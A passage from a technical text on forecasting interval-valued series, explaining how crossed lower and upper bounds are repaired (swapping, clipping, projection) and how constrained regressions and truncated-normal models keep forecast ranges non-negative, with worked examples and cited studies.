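Agbazo and Grenier (2019), in *Characterizing and avoiding physical inconsistency*, examined 78 simulations over Hudson Bay and also found that crossings occurred mainly when the simulated range was small, and that the difference between the biases of the minimum and the maximum mattered. Adjusting the settings of quantile mapping could not remove the crossings completely, although preserving each simulation's long-term trend reduced them. Agbazo and Grenier also support correcting the maximum and the range. ISIMIP3BASD, another correction method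 for climate models, likewise adjusts the range instead of both extremes.

Predicting the minimum and maximum temperatures with one model doesn't guarantee that they will be in the right order either. According to *Multi-variable Hard Physical Constraints for Climate Model Downscaling* (2023), Wang and Tian's earlier joint predictions still violated this order significantly.

### Swapping, clipping and projection

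Forecasters commonly repair crossed or out-of-range forecasts in one of three ways. Swapping exchanges crossed bounds, so a forecast low of 102 and a forecast high of 100 become [100, 102]. Clipping replaces any value beyond a fixed limit with that limit, so 102% becomes 100%. Projection replaces an invalid pair with the nearest valid one.

For a crossed pair, the nearest valid pair has both bounds at the midpoint. To see this, write the squared distance between two pairs as

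2 × (difference in centres)² + ½ × (difference in ranges)²

Projection makes a negative range valid with the smallest possible change, by raising the range to zero and keeping the centre. The forecast with a lower bound of 102 and an upper bound of 100 therefore becomes [101, 101]. Swapping the bounds also keeps the centre at 101, but changes the range from −2 to 2 rather than 0.

The Australian Bureau of Meteorology uses projection in its long-term temperature record. Trewin (2018) explains in *The Australian Climate Observations Reference Network* that the Bureau adjusts the daily maxima and minima of 112 stations separately to remove the effects of station moves and new instruments. If the raw maximum and minimum are very close, the adjusted minimum can end up above the adjusted maximum. On those days the Bureau sets both temperatures to their average, which leaves the daily mean unchanged.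 About 0.03% of days needed this repair, though the share was about 1% at Cabramurra, an exposed mountaintop site. In a record of roughly 3.5 million days, the repair changed temperatures by at least 1°C only 90 times.

Clipping a single series is a projection, because the limit is the valid value nearest to an out-of-range forecast. When a pair has both fixed limits and an order constraint, the result can depend on which repair comes first. Suppose the forecast minimum humidity is 104% and the forecast maximum is 98%. Averaging first gives 101 for both, and clipping then gives [100, 100], which is the nearest valid pair. Clipping first gives 100 and 98, which average to [99, 99], a pair further from the original forecast.

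When series must add up to a total, clipping one forecast can break the sum. If the sales forecasts for two shops are −2 and 12, with a total of 10, clipping the first to zero makes the shop forecasts add up to 12. The nearest valid forecasts are 0 and 11 for the shops and 11 for the total. *Optimal reconciliation with immutable forecasts* (2022) describes how to find such forecasts with quadratic programming, a standard technique for minimizing a sum of squares subject to linear constraints.

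Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* for TimesFM 2.5, a pretrained forecasting model from Google, lists an option, on by default, that clips negative forecasts to zero when the input contains no negative values. This suits sales and prices, but a series of autumn temperatures in Celsius may also contain no negative values, and the option would then rule out any forecast of frost.

### Why projection never raises the squared error

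Projection cannot increase the total squared error if the valid values form a convex set, meaning that every point on the straight line between any two valid points is also valid. The order constraint and fixed limits both define convex sets, since the average of two valid intervals is always valid.

Let p be the forecast, q its projection and z the actual outcome, which must be valid. For any t between 0 and 1, the point q + t(z − q) lies on the line from q to z, so it is valid too. It cannot be closer to p than q is, because q is the nearest valid point. Writing out the squared distances gives

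|p − q|² − 2t(p − q)·(z − q) + t²|z − q|² ≥ |p − q|²

Cancelling |p − q|², dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero leaves (p − q)·(z − q) ≤ 0. In geometric terms, the angle at q between the directions to the forecast and to the outcome is at least 90 degrees. Now expand the original squared error:

|p − z|² = |p − q|² + |q − z|² − 2(p − q)·(z − q)

The last term, including its minus sign, is zero or positive, so

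|q − z|² ≤ |p − z|² − |p − q|²

The squared error therefore falls by at least the square of the distance the forecast moved. *Geometry of nonlinear forecast reconciliation* (Nespoli, Biswas and Medici, 2025) proves the same inequality as part of a more general result on adjusting forecasts to satisfy known equations.

The guarantee covers the two bounds together, so the forecast of one bound can still get worse. If the actual interval is [102, 103] and the forecast has a low of 102 and a high of 100, projecting the forecast to [101, 101] raises the error in the low from 0 to 1 and reduces the error in the high from 3 to 2. The total squared error falls from 9 to 5.

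Other ways of making the pair valid have no such guarantee. A programmer might keep the forecast low of 102 and raise the high to match it, giving [102, 102]. If the actual interval is [90, 95], this increases the error in the high from 5 to 7 and leaves the error in the low at 12.

Projection can make a forecast worse if the set of valid points is not convex. Suppose the only valid points are those on a circle of radius 1, and the forecast is 0.1 to the right of its centre. Projection moves the forecast to the rightmost point of the circle. If the truth is the leftmost point, the error grows from 1.1 to 2. Forecasters meet curved constraints like this when they predict a ratio together with its parts, such as an unemployment rate, the number of unemployed people and the labour force. In *Forecast reconciliation with non-linear constraints*, Girolimetto, Panagiotelis and colleagues (2025)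 show that projection always helps if the forecast lies on the outer side of a convex curve or surface, but is not guaranteed to help in general.

### When swapping beats projection

Swapping a crossed low and high never increases the error. *Improving Point and Interval Estimates of Monotone Functions by Rearrangement* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon, 2008) proves this for estimates of any function that should never decrease. Sorting the estimated values brings them closer to the true function or leaves them equally far from it. A low and a high are the simplest case, a function with two values. The result holds for absolute errors, squared errors and the largest error, so swapping cannot worsen any of the bound-based distances used to score intervals.

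The table applies several repairs to a forecast low of 102 and a forecast high of 100 when the actual interval is [99, 103].

| Repair | Forecast low | Forecast high | Error in low | Error in high | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102 | 100 | 3 | −3 | 18 |
| Raise the high to the low | 102 | 102 | 3 | −1 | 10 |
| Projection | 101 | 101 | 2 | −2 | 8 |
| Average of projection and swapping | 100.5 | 101.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 4.5 |
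| Swapping | 100 | 102 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

Swapping wins here, but not always. Let g be the crossing gap, the amount by which the forecast low exceeds the forecast high, and let R be the actual range. The forecast range is −g without repair, 0 after projection and g after swapping. If e is the error in the centre, which is the same in all three cases, the total squared errors are

no repair: 2e² + ½(R + g)²

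projection: 2e² + ½R²

swapping: 2e² + ½(R − g)²

Swapping is more accurate than projection when (R − g)² is less than R². Expanding the square gives g² < 2gR, or g < 2R, so the crossing gap must be less than twice the true range. In the example, the gap is 2 and the true range is 4, so swapping is clearly more accurate. If the actual interval had been [100.75, 101.25], with a range of 0.5, projection would have had a squared error of 0.125 and swapping 1.125.

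Chernozhukov and colleagues also conclude, in more general terms, that sorting is better when the true function is steep and projection is better when it is flat. They point out that any weighted average of the two repairs improves on the original estimate. For a crossed pair, the equal average has a range of half the gap and beats both repairs when the true range is between a quarter and three quarters of the gap.

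The forecaster doesn't know the true range in advance but usually has a good idea of its normal size. On the Russian April day, the forecasts crossed by 5.5 degrees, so swapping would beat projection if the true range was above 2.75 degrees. Swapping is usually better when the forecasts cross by a small fraction of the usual range. A third repair, also suggested by the formulas, is to keep the centre and set the range to the average observed on past days when the model's forecasts crossed. This needs a reasonable number of past crossings to work well.

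### What repair leaves undone

A projected forecast has a range of zero, which is valid but rarely plausible. For a share, it would mean trading at a single price all day. The efficiency rate also remains undefined, because the forecast interval still has no length.

With swapping, a more negative forecast range produces a wider repaired interval. In the earlier example of straight trends in the low and the high, the forecast range is 0.5 on day 6, −1 on day 7, −2.5 on day 8 and −4 on day 9. Projection changes these to 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, while swapping changes them to 0.5, 1, 2.5 and 4, so the swapped range grows even though the trends point to a shrinking range.

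Repairing simulated futures distorts their distribution. If the forecast is 98% with a standard deviation of 2 points, clipping moves the 16% of simulated values above 100% to exactly 100%, even if the real series has never touched that limit. This lowers the average of the simulations from 98% to about 97.8%. Repairing crossed bounds raises the average simulated range. If the forecast range and its standard deviation are both 1, the average rises to 1.08 with projection and 1.17 with swapping. Projection also gives 16% of the simulated days a range of exactly zero.

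Repair can also make stated probabilities inaccurate. Forecasters often build a prediction interval for a single value from two estimated quantiles, such as the 5% and 95% quantiles, which can also cross. *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing* (2007) shows that sorting crossed quantile curves reduces their estimation error. But *Relaxed Quantile Regression* (2024) notes that an interval made by swapping crossed bounds will not contain the future value as often as it should. Both can hold because sorting can bring the estimates closer to the true quantiles but not close enough to give the right coverage.

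Finally, repairing a crossed forecast doesn't correct the model that produced it. Suppose a model's forecast ranges are always 3 degrees too small. A day with a true range of 2 gets a forecast of −1, which is caught and repaired, while a day with a true range of 5 gets a forecast of 2, which is just as wrong but passes the check for crossings. Some methods address crossings during training instead, such as the neural network in *Interval-valued Data Prediction via Regularized Artificial Neural Network* (2018), which penalizes them.

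Forecasters who repair their output should first record when the crossings occurred and how large they were, because the pattern can help locate the fault. In Thrasher and colleagues' simulations, the crossings occurred mostly in the snowmelt season, and their frequency correlated closely with each climate model's error in representing how melting snow changes the reflection of sunlight (r² = 0.87). This correlation gives climate modellers a specific process to investigate, though it doesn't prove that snow caused the crossings.

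## Regression on centres and ranges with restricted coefficients

A forecaster can restrict the model during fitting so that its forecast ranges never fall below zero, rather than repair crossed forecasts afterwards. The best-known restrictions come from linear regressions that predict one interval from others. In a time series, the predictors can be past intervals of the same series or the latest interval of another series.

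In the formulas below, L, U, C and R are the lower bound, upper bound, centre and range of the interval being forecast, and l, u, c and r are the same quantities for a predictor. Each additional predictor adds a similar term.

### The centre method

Billard and Diday introduced the centre method in 2000. It fits one regression to the centres and then applies the same coefficients to each bound:

C = b₀ + b₁c + error

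L̂ = b₀ + b₁l, Û = b₀ + b₁u

Subtracting the forecast low from the forecast high gives R̂ = b₁r, so with one predictor the forecasts cross whenever the slope is negative and the predictor has a positive range. For example, if electricity demand for heating is 100 − 2 × temperature, the method forecasts a low of 90 and a high of 80 on a day with temperatures from 5 to 10 degrees. The relationship is right, but the bounds are reversed because demand is lowest when the temperature is highest. Swapping them corrects the forecast here, and the rules of regression by set arithmetic include this swap. With several predictors, the forecasts cross only if the terms with negative slopes outweigh the others.

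Valid forecast ranges can still be poor, because the slope comes from the centres and the range has no intercept of its own. If the centre depends on its previous value with a slope of 0.9, each forecast range is 90% of the one before. A range of 8 shrinks to 2.8 after ten days, even if the series' normal range is 8.

Lima Neto and colleagues proposed a version that requires every coefficient to be non-negative. This prevents crossing, but in the heating example it would set the slope to zero and lose all the information in the temperature.

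### Separate equations for the two bounds

The MinMax method predicts the low from the predictor's low and the high from its high:

L = a₀ + a₁l + error, U = b₀ + b₁u + error

*A parametrized approach for linear regression of interval data* also credits this method to Billard and Diday. The forecast range is

R̂ = (b₀ − a₀) + b₁r + (b₁ − a₁)l

The last term depends on the level of the predictor, so the forecasts can cross when the two slopes differ. For example, let L̂ = 2 + 0.9l and Û = 6 + 0.6u. The interval [12, 20] gives a valid forecast of [12.8, 18], but [20, 21] gives a low of 20 and a high of 18.6. The forecasts cannot cross if the slopes are equal and non-negative and the intercept for the high is at least the intercept for the low, but the fitting does not enforce these conditions.

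### The centre and range method

Lima Neto and De Carvalho's centre and range method, from 2008, gives the range its own regression:

C = b₀ + b₁c + error, R = g₀ + g₁r + error

The two forecasts together give the bounds. Using half-ranges throughout would halve the intercept g₀ but leave the slopes and the forecast bounds unchanged.

This removes the main weakness of the centre method, since a negative slope for the centres no longer affects the range. In the heating example, demand can fall with temperature while its range grows with the temperature range. But the forecast bounds still cross if g₀ + g₁r is negative, which requires a negative intercept or slope. If R̂ = −2 + 1.5r, they cross whenever the predictor's range is below 1.33.

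### Requiring non-negative coefficients

In *Constrained linear regression models for symbolic interval-valued variables* (2010), Lima Neto and De Carvalho added the restriction that every coefficient in the range equation, including the intercept, must be zero or positive. The centre equation stays unrestricted, according to *Constrained Centre and Range Method*, Lima Neto, de Souza Filho and Marinho's documentation for their R implementation.

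The proof that this prevents crossing is short. With p predictors, the forecast is

R̂ = g₀ + g₁r₁ + … + gₚrₚ

Observed ranges are never negative, so a sum of ranges multiplied by non-negative coefficients cannot be negative either, whatever values the predictors take in future. This also holds several steps ahead, because each non-negative forecast range can serve as a predictor for the next. However, the proof covers only point forecasts, so simulated ranges can still be negative. Regressions with truncated errors address this problem.

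The proof also requires predictors that cannot be negative. Yesterday's change in the centre can have either sign, so it cannot enter the range equation directly. The model therefore cannot capture the effect that Arroyo and colleagues found in the S&P 500, where a rise in the centre tended to narrow the next day's range. A partial solution is to use the size of any fall in the centre as a predictor, set to zero on days without one. With a positive coefficient, a fall then widens the predicted range.

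Non-negative coefficients would be necessary if the predictor ranges could take any non-negative values. The forecast equals g₀ when all the ranges are zero, so g₀ could not be negative, and a negative slope would make the forecast negative once its predictor's range was large enough. But real ranges stay within narrower limits. For example, R̂ = 15 − 0.5r gives valid forecasts for every range up to 30, so if the ranges never exceed 30, the restriction is not needed to prevent negative forecasts.

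### What the restriction costs when a slope is negative

Suppose that a series' range follows

R(t) = 15 − 0.5R(t−1) + noise

where the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A wide day tends to precede a narrow one. The average range is 15/1.5 = 10. If V is the variance of the range, then V = 0.25V + 1, so V = 4/3 and the standard deviation is about 1.15. Almost all ranges lie between 6 and 14, and the corresponding forecasts lie between 8 and 12. A crossing is practically impossible.

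The restriction still binds. The sum of squared errors is a U-shaped function of the slope with its minimum at −0.5, so the best non-negative slope is zero. The intercept becomes 10, and the model forecasts a range of 10 every day. Its one-step squared error is the variance of the series, 4/3, which is a third higher than the unrestricted model's error of 1. The restriction prevents no crossings in this example.

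For any slope g between −1 and 0, the restriction multiplies the one-step-ahead squared error by 1/(1 − g²). This is an increase of 10% for a slope of −0.3 and 178% for a slope of −0.8. The increase shrinks at longer horizons. In the example, the unrestricted model's squared error two steps ahead is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so the restriction adds 7%.

A combined score can hide this loss of accuracy. If the error in the centre has a standard deviation of 2, the average squared distance between forecast and outcome is 4 + 1/4 = 4.25 without the restriction and 4 + 1/3 = 4.33 with it, an increase of 2%.

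A slope of −0.5 on the previous range would be unusual for share prices, because volatile days tend to follow each other. Negative coefficients are more likely at the second lag or beyond. Suppose that

R(t) = 3 + 0.9R(t−1) − 0.2R(t−2) + noise

The average range is again 10. The restriction removes the second lag, and the slope on the first lag falls from 0.9 to 0.75. The squared error rises by only 4%, because the new slope offsets most of the accuracy lost by dropping the second lag.

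The restriction can also improve forecasts. If the true slope is slightly positive but a small sample gives a negative estimate, replacing the estimate with zero brings it closer to the true slope. Xu (2010), in *Symbolic Data Analysis: Interval-valued Data Regression*, objects that forcing the coefficients to be positive misleads when the true relationship is negative. This is right, but a negative estimate alone does not show that the true relationship is negative.

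### Solving the restricted least-squares problem

The centre and range equations share no coefficients, so the forecaster can fit them separately, using ordinary least squares for the centre and non-negative least squares for the range. Lawson and Hanson published a standard algorithm for non-negative least squares in 1974.

Fitting the equation without restrictions and then setting negative coefficients to zero does not solve the problem. Giordani's *Linear regression analysis for interval-valued data based on the Lasso technique* gives a small example with four half-ranges to predict, three predictors and no intercept.

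| Half-range to predict | Predictor 1 | Predictor 2 | Predictor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.4 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The coefficients −1.5, 1 and −0.5 fit all four rows perfectly. In the first row, for example, −1.5 × 2.4 + 1 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.9. Replacing the two negative coefficients with zero would raise that prediction to 5, because the coefficient of 1 fits the data only in combination with the other two.

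Lawson and Hanson's algorithm starts with every coefficient at zero, so the errors equal the values to predict. For each predictor, it multiplies the predictor's values by the errors and adds up the products. A positive total means raising that predictor's coefficient would reduce the squared error. Here the totals are 2.66, 6.65 and 2.88, so the algorithm frees predictor 2's coefficient because its total is the largest.

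Least squares with predictor 2 alone gives a coefficient of 0.14. With the new errors, the totals are −0.37 for predictor 1 and 0.53 for predictor 3, so the algorithm frees predictor 3 as well. Refitting gives coefficients of 0.11 and 0.10. The total for predictor 1 is now −0.16, so raising its coefficient above zero would increase the error, and the algorithm stops. If a refit makes a freed coefficient negative, the algorithm moves from the old coefficients towards the new ones only until the first coefficient reaches zero. It then fixes that coefficient at zero and refits the rest.

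The sum of squared errors is 0.23, the lowest possible with non-negative coefficients. The unrestricted fit has no error, and its four predictions are also valid. MATLAB's function for this problem is lsqnonneg. MathWorks' *Least-Squares (Model Fitting) Algorithms* also lists lsqlin, which accepts more general linear restrictions, including restrictions on the fitted ranges.

### Giordani's restriction on the fitted ranges

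Giordani's method lets the coefficients have any sign, as long as the fitted half-range is non-negative for every observation in the data. It would therefore allow the perfect fit in the four-row example and the slope of −0.5 in the example of alternating ranges.

The method also links the equations for the centre and the half-range. If the centre equation has coefficients b₀, b₁, …, bₚ, the half-range equation has coefficients b₀ + a₀, b₁ + a₁, …, bₚ + aₚ. The fit minimizes

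(sum of squared centre errors) + θ × (sum of squared half-range errors)

subject to the condition on the fitted half-ranges and to

|a₀| + |a₁| + … + |aₚ| ≤ t

The limit t on the sum of absolute values comes from the lasso, a regression method that shrinks coefficients and sets some of them exactly to zero. With t = 0, the two equations have the same coefficients. With a large t, the limit has no effect and the forecaster fits two separate regressions. Giordani suggests θ = 1/3 and recommends choosing t by cross-validation, which repeatedly leaves out part of the data and measures how well the model predicts it.

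Restricting the fitted ranges gives a weaker guarantee than restricting the coefficients. It ensures non-negative forecasts only when the predictor values are weighted averages, with non-negative weights, of values in the fitting data, or positive multiples of such averages if the equation has no intercept. With the perfect-fit coefficients from the four-row example, new half-ranges of 2, 1 and 0 give a prediction of −1.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = −2. With one predictor and an intercept, the guarantee covers only ranges between the smallest and largest in the data, so a range larger than any before could lead to a crossing. The forecaster can extend the guarantee by also requiring non-negative predictions at a few extreme but plausible predictor values.

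Giordani tested the method on 1,440 simulated data sets, with 60 to 150 observations and 6 to 15 coefficients per equation. The average error in the centre coefficients was 0.02 at the lowest noise level and 0.26 at the highest, while the error in the differences a₁, …, aₚ rose from 0.09 to 0.47. The average computing time rose from 0.07 seconds with 6 coefficients to 27 seconds with 15, because the number of inequalities needed for the lasso limit doubles with each extra coefficient. The algorithm recovered the known coefficients reasonably well when the noise was low, but the simulations did not compare its predictions with those of the constrained centre and range method.

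### Results for eleven patients

Lima Neto and De Carvalho tested their restriction on simulated data, with and without dependence between centres and ranges. They scored the predictions by root mean squared error and squared correlation, and used the mean squared error of the coefficients to study the bias the restriction causes. They also tested it on real data.

A small data set that recurs in this literature gives the pulse rate, systolic blood pressure and diastolic blood pressure of eleven patients as intervals. The task is to predict the pulse interval from the two pressures. *Shrinkage linear regression for symbolic interval-valued variables* (Rodríguez, 2024) reports root mean squared errors for the centre method and the centre and range method. Fitting the other two methods to the same data completes the comparison. All errors are in beats per minute and are calculated on the same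 patients used to fit the models.

| Method | Error in low | Error in high |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 11.1 | 10.4 |
| MinMax | 10.4 | 9.7 |
| Centre and range | 9.8 | 8.9 |
| Constrained centre and range | 9.7 | 9.2 |

The centre method does worst, partly because its predicted ranges average 15.4 beats, while the actual ranges average 22.4. The unrestricted range equation is

R̂ = 20.2 − 0.15 × systolic range + 0.35 × diastolic range

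The restriction sets the systolic slope to zero, and refitting gives R̂ = 18.0 + 0.21 × diastolic range. This raises the squared error of the range by 6% and the combined squared error of the two bounds by about 1.5%. The unrestricted equation gives ranges between 17 and 27 beats, so the restriction was not needed to keep the lower bound below the upper. The restriction loses little accuracy because even the unrestricted equation explains only 9% of the variation in the ranges.

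The signs of these slopes depend on a single patient. Rodríguez's table lists the seventh patient's systolic pressure as 140 to 150 and the diastolic pressure as 60 to 100, but the published predictions match data in which the two are swapped. Giordani's results for the same patients match the order in the table. With that order, the unrestricted slopes are 0.03 for systolic and −0.17 for diastolic pressure. The restriction then removes the diastolic range instead, which raises the squared error of the range by 3%.

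Giordani argues that the constrained method misses a negative relationship in these data. The only negative slope in Giordani's half-range equation is −0.07, for systolic pressure. The centre equation has the same slope, and Giordani's method favours equal slopes. A separate regression on the ranges gives 0.03, so the −0.07 reflects the centres more than the ranges. On a second data set, with 59 hospital patients, all of Giordani's half-range coefficients were positive and the order constraint did not bind.

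### Hao and Guo's joint model

Hao and Guo (2017), in *Constrained center and range joint model for interval-valued symbolic data regression*, use the centres and ranges of the predictors in both equations. This lets the level of a predictor affect the predicted range, as in a VAR. For every observation in the fitting data, the model must satisfy three conditions:

R̂ ≥ 0, Û ≥ L, L̂ ≤ U

The first condition keeps each fitted lower bound from exceeding the upper bound. The other two make each fitted interval overlap or touch the actual one. These two conditions involve both the centre and the range, so the forecaster has to fit both equations at once. The problem is least squares with linear inequality constraints, which standard software can solve.

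The overlap conditions can widen the fitted intervals. If the actual interval is [99, 103] and the fitted one is [104, 108], lowering the fitted centre by 1 would make them touch, and so would increasing the fitted range by 2, to [103, 109]. One badly fitting observation can therefore change the predicted ranges for all the others. The conditions apply only to the fitting data, since the actual bounds of a future interval are unknown.

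*A Constrained Spatial Autoregressive Model for Interval-valued data* (Huang, 2022) extends this model to neighbouring areas whose centres influence each other. The simulations include a case without such influence, where Hao and Guo's model is correct. Huang compared Hao and Guo's model with an unconstrained model that had an unnecessary spatial term, holding back a tenth of the observations for testing and averaging over 75 repetitions. The table shows the results for 500 observations on a grid.

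| Noise | Model | Error in low | Error in high | Overlap ratio | Intervals missed entirely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Hao and Guo | 10.97 | 11.03 | 0.776 | 0 |
| Lower | Unconstrained | 10.98 | 11.05 | 0.776 | 0 |
| Higher | Hao and Guo | 18.38 | 18.10 | 0.671 | 0.08 |
| Higher | Unconstrained | 18.10 | 18.00 | 0.672 | 1.00 |

The constraints make almost no difference when there is less noise. When there is more, they slightly increase the errors but reduce the average number of predicted intervals that miss the actual one completely. This reduction should be treated with caution because the unconstrained model had exactly one such miss in each of the 75 repetitions, which is very unlikely if every repetition used a new random test set.

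The simulation also barely tests the order constraint. Every simulated half-range was at least 12.5 before noise was added, so a sensible fit would not produce negative ranges even without the constraint. Any differences come from the overlap conditions.

### Shrinkage, Bayesian and nonparametric versions

Rodríguez adds shrinkage to the centre method and to the centre and range method. Ridge regression penalizes large squared coefficients, the lasso penalizes large absolute ones, and the elastic net combines the two penalties. Rodríguez acknowledges that none of these versions guarantees ordered bounds. Shrinkage can still make crossings less likely, because it pulls the slopes towards zero and the forecast range towards the average range, which is positive. The ridge and lasso versions of the centre and range method predicted almost the same range for all eleven patients, about 22.4 beats.

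The gains look larger in Rodríguez's data on violent crime in 46 American states, with 102 interval predictors. Compared with the ordinary centre and range method, the lasso reduced the error from 0.066 to 0.033 for the lower bound and from 0.170 to 0.091 for the upper bound. But the ordinary method is a weak benchmark here because it uses least squares, which has no unique solution when there are more predictors than observations.

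*A parametrized approach for linear regression of interval data* lets the data determine which point inside each predictor interval to use, instead of fixing it at a bound or the centre. It checks whether the predicted bounds will be in order and, if necessary, transforms the response, so the coefficients can keep their signs. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A heteroscedastic parametric method with Bayesian inference for interval-valued regression models*, extend this approach by letting the error variance of each bound depend on the predictors. They model the logarithm of the variance, which keeps the variance positive but not the range. Their equations treat the errors in the two bounds as independent and do not restrict the order of the predicted means, so the bounds can cross in both point forecasts and simulated outcomes.

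The argument for non-negative coefficients also works without a linear model. If the forecast range is non-negative when all predictor ranges are zero, and never falls when one of them rises, it can never be negative. *Nonparametric estimation and forecasting of interval-valued time series regression models with constraints* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024) estimates flexible curves under restrictions such as this kind of monotonicity. Its model forecast the equity premium, the extra return on shares over safe assets, better than some popular alternatives. Monotonicity alone doesn't keep the bounds in order, since a rising curve can start below zero. It would also exclude the alternating ranges in R(t) = 15 − 0.5R(t−1), as non-negative coefficients do.

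## Probability models that build in the order of the bounds

Non-negative coefficients keep point forecasts in order, but a simulated low can still exceed the simulated high because the random errors are unrestricted. A probability model prevents this in both point forecasts and simulations if it gives zero probability to pairs whose low exceeds their high. One such model truncates an ordinary error distribution to exclude those pairs. Another treats the low and the high as the smallest and largest of many hidden values.

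### Cutting crossed pairs out of the error distribution

Gonzalez-Rivera and Lin (2013), in *Constrained Regression for Interval-Valued Data*, start from linear equations for the low and the high, as in a VAR, and give the two errors a joint normal distribution. They then require the high to be at least as large as the low. This truncates the distribution by removing crossed pairs and raising the probabilities of the remaining pairs in proportion, so they still add up to one. To simulate from the model, a forecaster draws pairs from the untruncated normal distribution and discards any that cross. Unlike projection, truncation doesn't create days with a range of exactly zero.

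Truncation also changes the average forecast. Let m be the range that the equations give before truncation, and s the standard deviation of its error. The average range among the valid pairs is

E(R | R ≥ 0) = m + s × λ(m/s), with λ(x) = φ(x)/Φ(x)

Here φ is the standard normal density, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Statisticians call λ the inverse Mills ratio. The formula can be derived by writing the range as R = m + sz, where z is a standard normal variable. The pair is valid if z is at least −m/s, which has probability Φ(m/s). The average of z over these values is the integral of zφ(z) from −m/s to infinity, divided by Φ(m/s). The derivative of φ(z) is −zφ(z), so the integral equals φ(m/s), and the average of z is λ(m/s).

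The table shows the effect of truncation, with all ranges in units of s.

| Range before truncation | Share of pairs cut off | Average range after truncation | Standard deviation after truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84% | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 1.01 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 16% | 1.29 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.06 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.00 | 0.99 |

Truncation doubles the average range when m is 0.5 standard deviations, but changes almost nothing when m is 3 standard deviations, where the model is practically an ordinary VAR. The average after truncation is positive even when m is negative, so the point forecasts of the bounds cannot cross either.

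The correction to the range comes partly from a lower low and partly from a higher high. Zhong, Zhang and Li (2020), in *A Constrained Interval-Valued Linear Regression Model*, give the average errors of the valid pairs:

low: −λ(m/s) × (σ_L² − ρσ_Lσ_U)/s

high: λ(m/s) × (σ_U² − ρσ_Lσ_U)/s

σ_L and σ_U are the standard deviations of the two errors, and ρ is their correlation. If the standard deviations are equal, each bound moves by half the correction. If the errors are uncorrelated and the low's errors have twice the standard deviation of the high's, the low moves by four fifths of the correction.

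### Why least squares gives the wrong coefficients

Ordinary least squares omits the correction term. This term depends on m, which depends on the past bounds, so the estimated coefficients absorb part of it. When m rises, the correction shrinks, so the average valid range rises by only a fraction 1 − λ(x)[x + λ(x)] of the rise in m, where x = m/s. This fraction is 0.49 at x = 0.5 and 0.99 at x = 3. If x stays close to 0.5, least squares therefore estimates only about half the true effect of each predictor on the range. More observations do not remove this error, so the estimator is inconsistent.

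The damage to forecasts is smaller, because forecasting requires the average valid range, not the coefficients behind it. A straight line fitted to the averages at −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 has a slope of only 0.62, but its error at each point is at most a quarter of s. The line fails outside that region. At −2 it gives a range of −0.33, meaning the bounds cross, while the correct average is 0.37.

### The two-step estimators

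Fitting the whole model by maximum likelihood is possible but slow, so Gonzalez-Rivera and Lin propose a two-step procedure. The first step uses only the ranges. It chooses the coefficients of m, which is a linear function of past lows and highs, and the value of s to maximize the sum over all days of

log φ((R − m)/s) − log s − log Φ(m/s)

The first two terms are those of an ordinary regression with normal errors, and the third accounts for the missing negative ranges. The model is a standard truncated regression, which Stata's *truncreg* command fits with the lower limit set to zero. Zhong and colleagues' printed formula leaves out −log s, but an implementation needs this term because the likelihood can grow without limit if it is omitted.

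The second step calculates λ(m/s) for each day and adds it as an extra predictor to the equations for the low and the high:

Lₜ = k₁ + aLₜ₋₁ + bUₜ₋₁ + c₁λₜ + error

Uₜ = k₂ + cLₜ₋₁ + dUₜ₋₁ + c₂λₜ + error

Least squares can now estimate the coefficients consistently, since the correction term is in the equations.

However, this step can run into multicollinearity, meaning that one predictor is almost a linear combination of the others. The curve λ(x) is nearly straight over a short interval of x. For example, it falls from 1.53 at −1 to 1.14 at −0.5 and 0.80 at 0. If m/s stays within a short interval, λ is almost a linear function of the past lows and highs, which are already in the equations, and least squares can't separate their effects. The modified two-step estimator replaces least squares in the second step with minimum-distance estimation, which chooses the coefficients that imply values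 as close as possible to quantities already estimated. In Gonzalez-Rivera and Lin's simulations, both estimators performed well, but the modified one was better when multicollinearity arose, whether truncation was mild or severe.

Zhong and colleagues add a third step to handle unequal error variances. Truncation reduces the error variance most when m/s is low (see the last column of the table), but ordinary least squares weights all observations equally. The third step estimates the variances and covariance of the two errors for each observation, then refits the equations by weighted least squares. Zhong and colleagues find that this gives more precise coefficients than the two-step method. They assume independent observations, so their result does not directly cover models that use a series' own past.

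### Truncation in share returns

Gonzalez-Rivera and Lin applied their model to daily low and high returns of the S&P 500. They found that truncation was very severe during and after the 2008 financial crisis and concluded that least-squares estimates for this period should not be trusted.

No observed low exceeded the high, so "severe" describes the fitted distribution before truncation. Changing volatility may explain part of the result. Buansing, Golan and Ullah, in *Information-Theoretic Approach for Forecasting Interval-Valued SP500 Daily Returns*, report that the variance of the low return rose from 0.17 in 2004–2006 to 1.06 in 2007–2015, and the variance of the high return rose from 0.16 to 0.84. The correlation between the two fell from 0.58 to 0.30. These figures imply that the standard deviation of the range tripled, from 0.37 to 1.16 percentage points. The years after 2007 mix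 many quiet days with a few very wide ones. A truncated normal distribution with a single s can approximate that mixture only if m is close to zero or negative, which looks like severe truncation.

Luo and González-Rivera (2024), in *A Truncated Mixture Transition Model for Interval-Valued Time Series*, warn that the consistency of the 2013 estimators depends heavily on normal errors. They replace the single truncated normal distribution with a weighted sum of several, each with its own VAR equations and error variances. Their estimation algorithm treats discarded pairs as missing data. If a pair has a 69% chance of being valid on a given day, the expected number of discarded pairs for each observed one is 0.31/0.69, or about 0.45. The algorithm fits the equations to the observed and expected discarded pairs together, recalculates the probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates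 settle.

Luo and González-Rivera fitted the mixture to IBM's daily low and high returns from January 2004 to April 2018. The best specification had four components. The two largest had a combined weight of 75% and described calm periods. The order constraint was binding only in the two smaller components, one of which had a weight of about 9% and captured the most volatile days. The 2013 model, which has only one component, did not capture enough of the changes in variance. This supports the view that fitting a single truncated distribution confuses volatility with truncation, although the evidence comes from one share.

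### The low and the high as extremes of hidden draws

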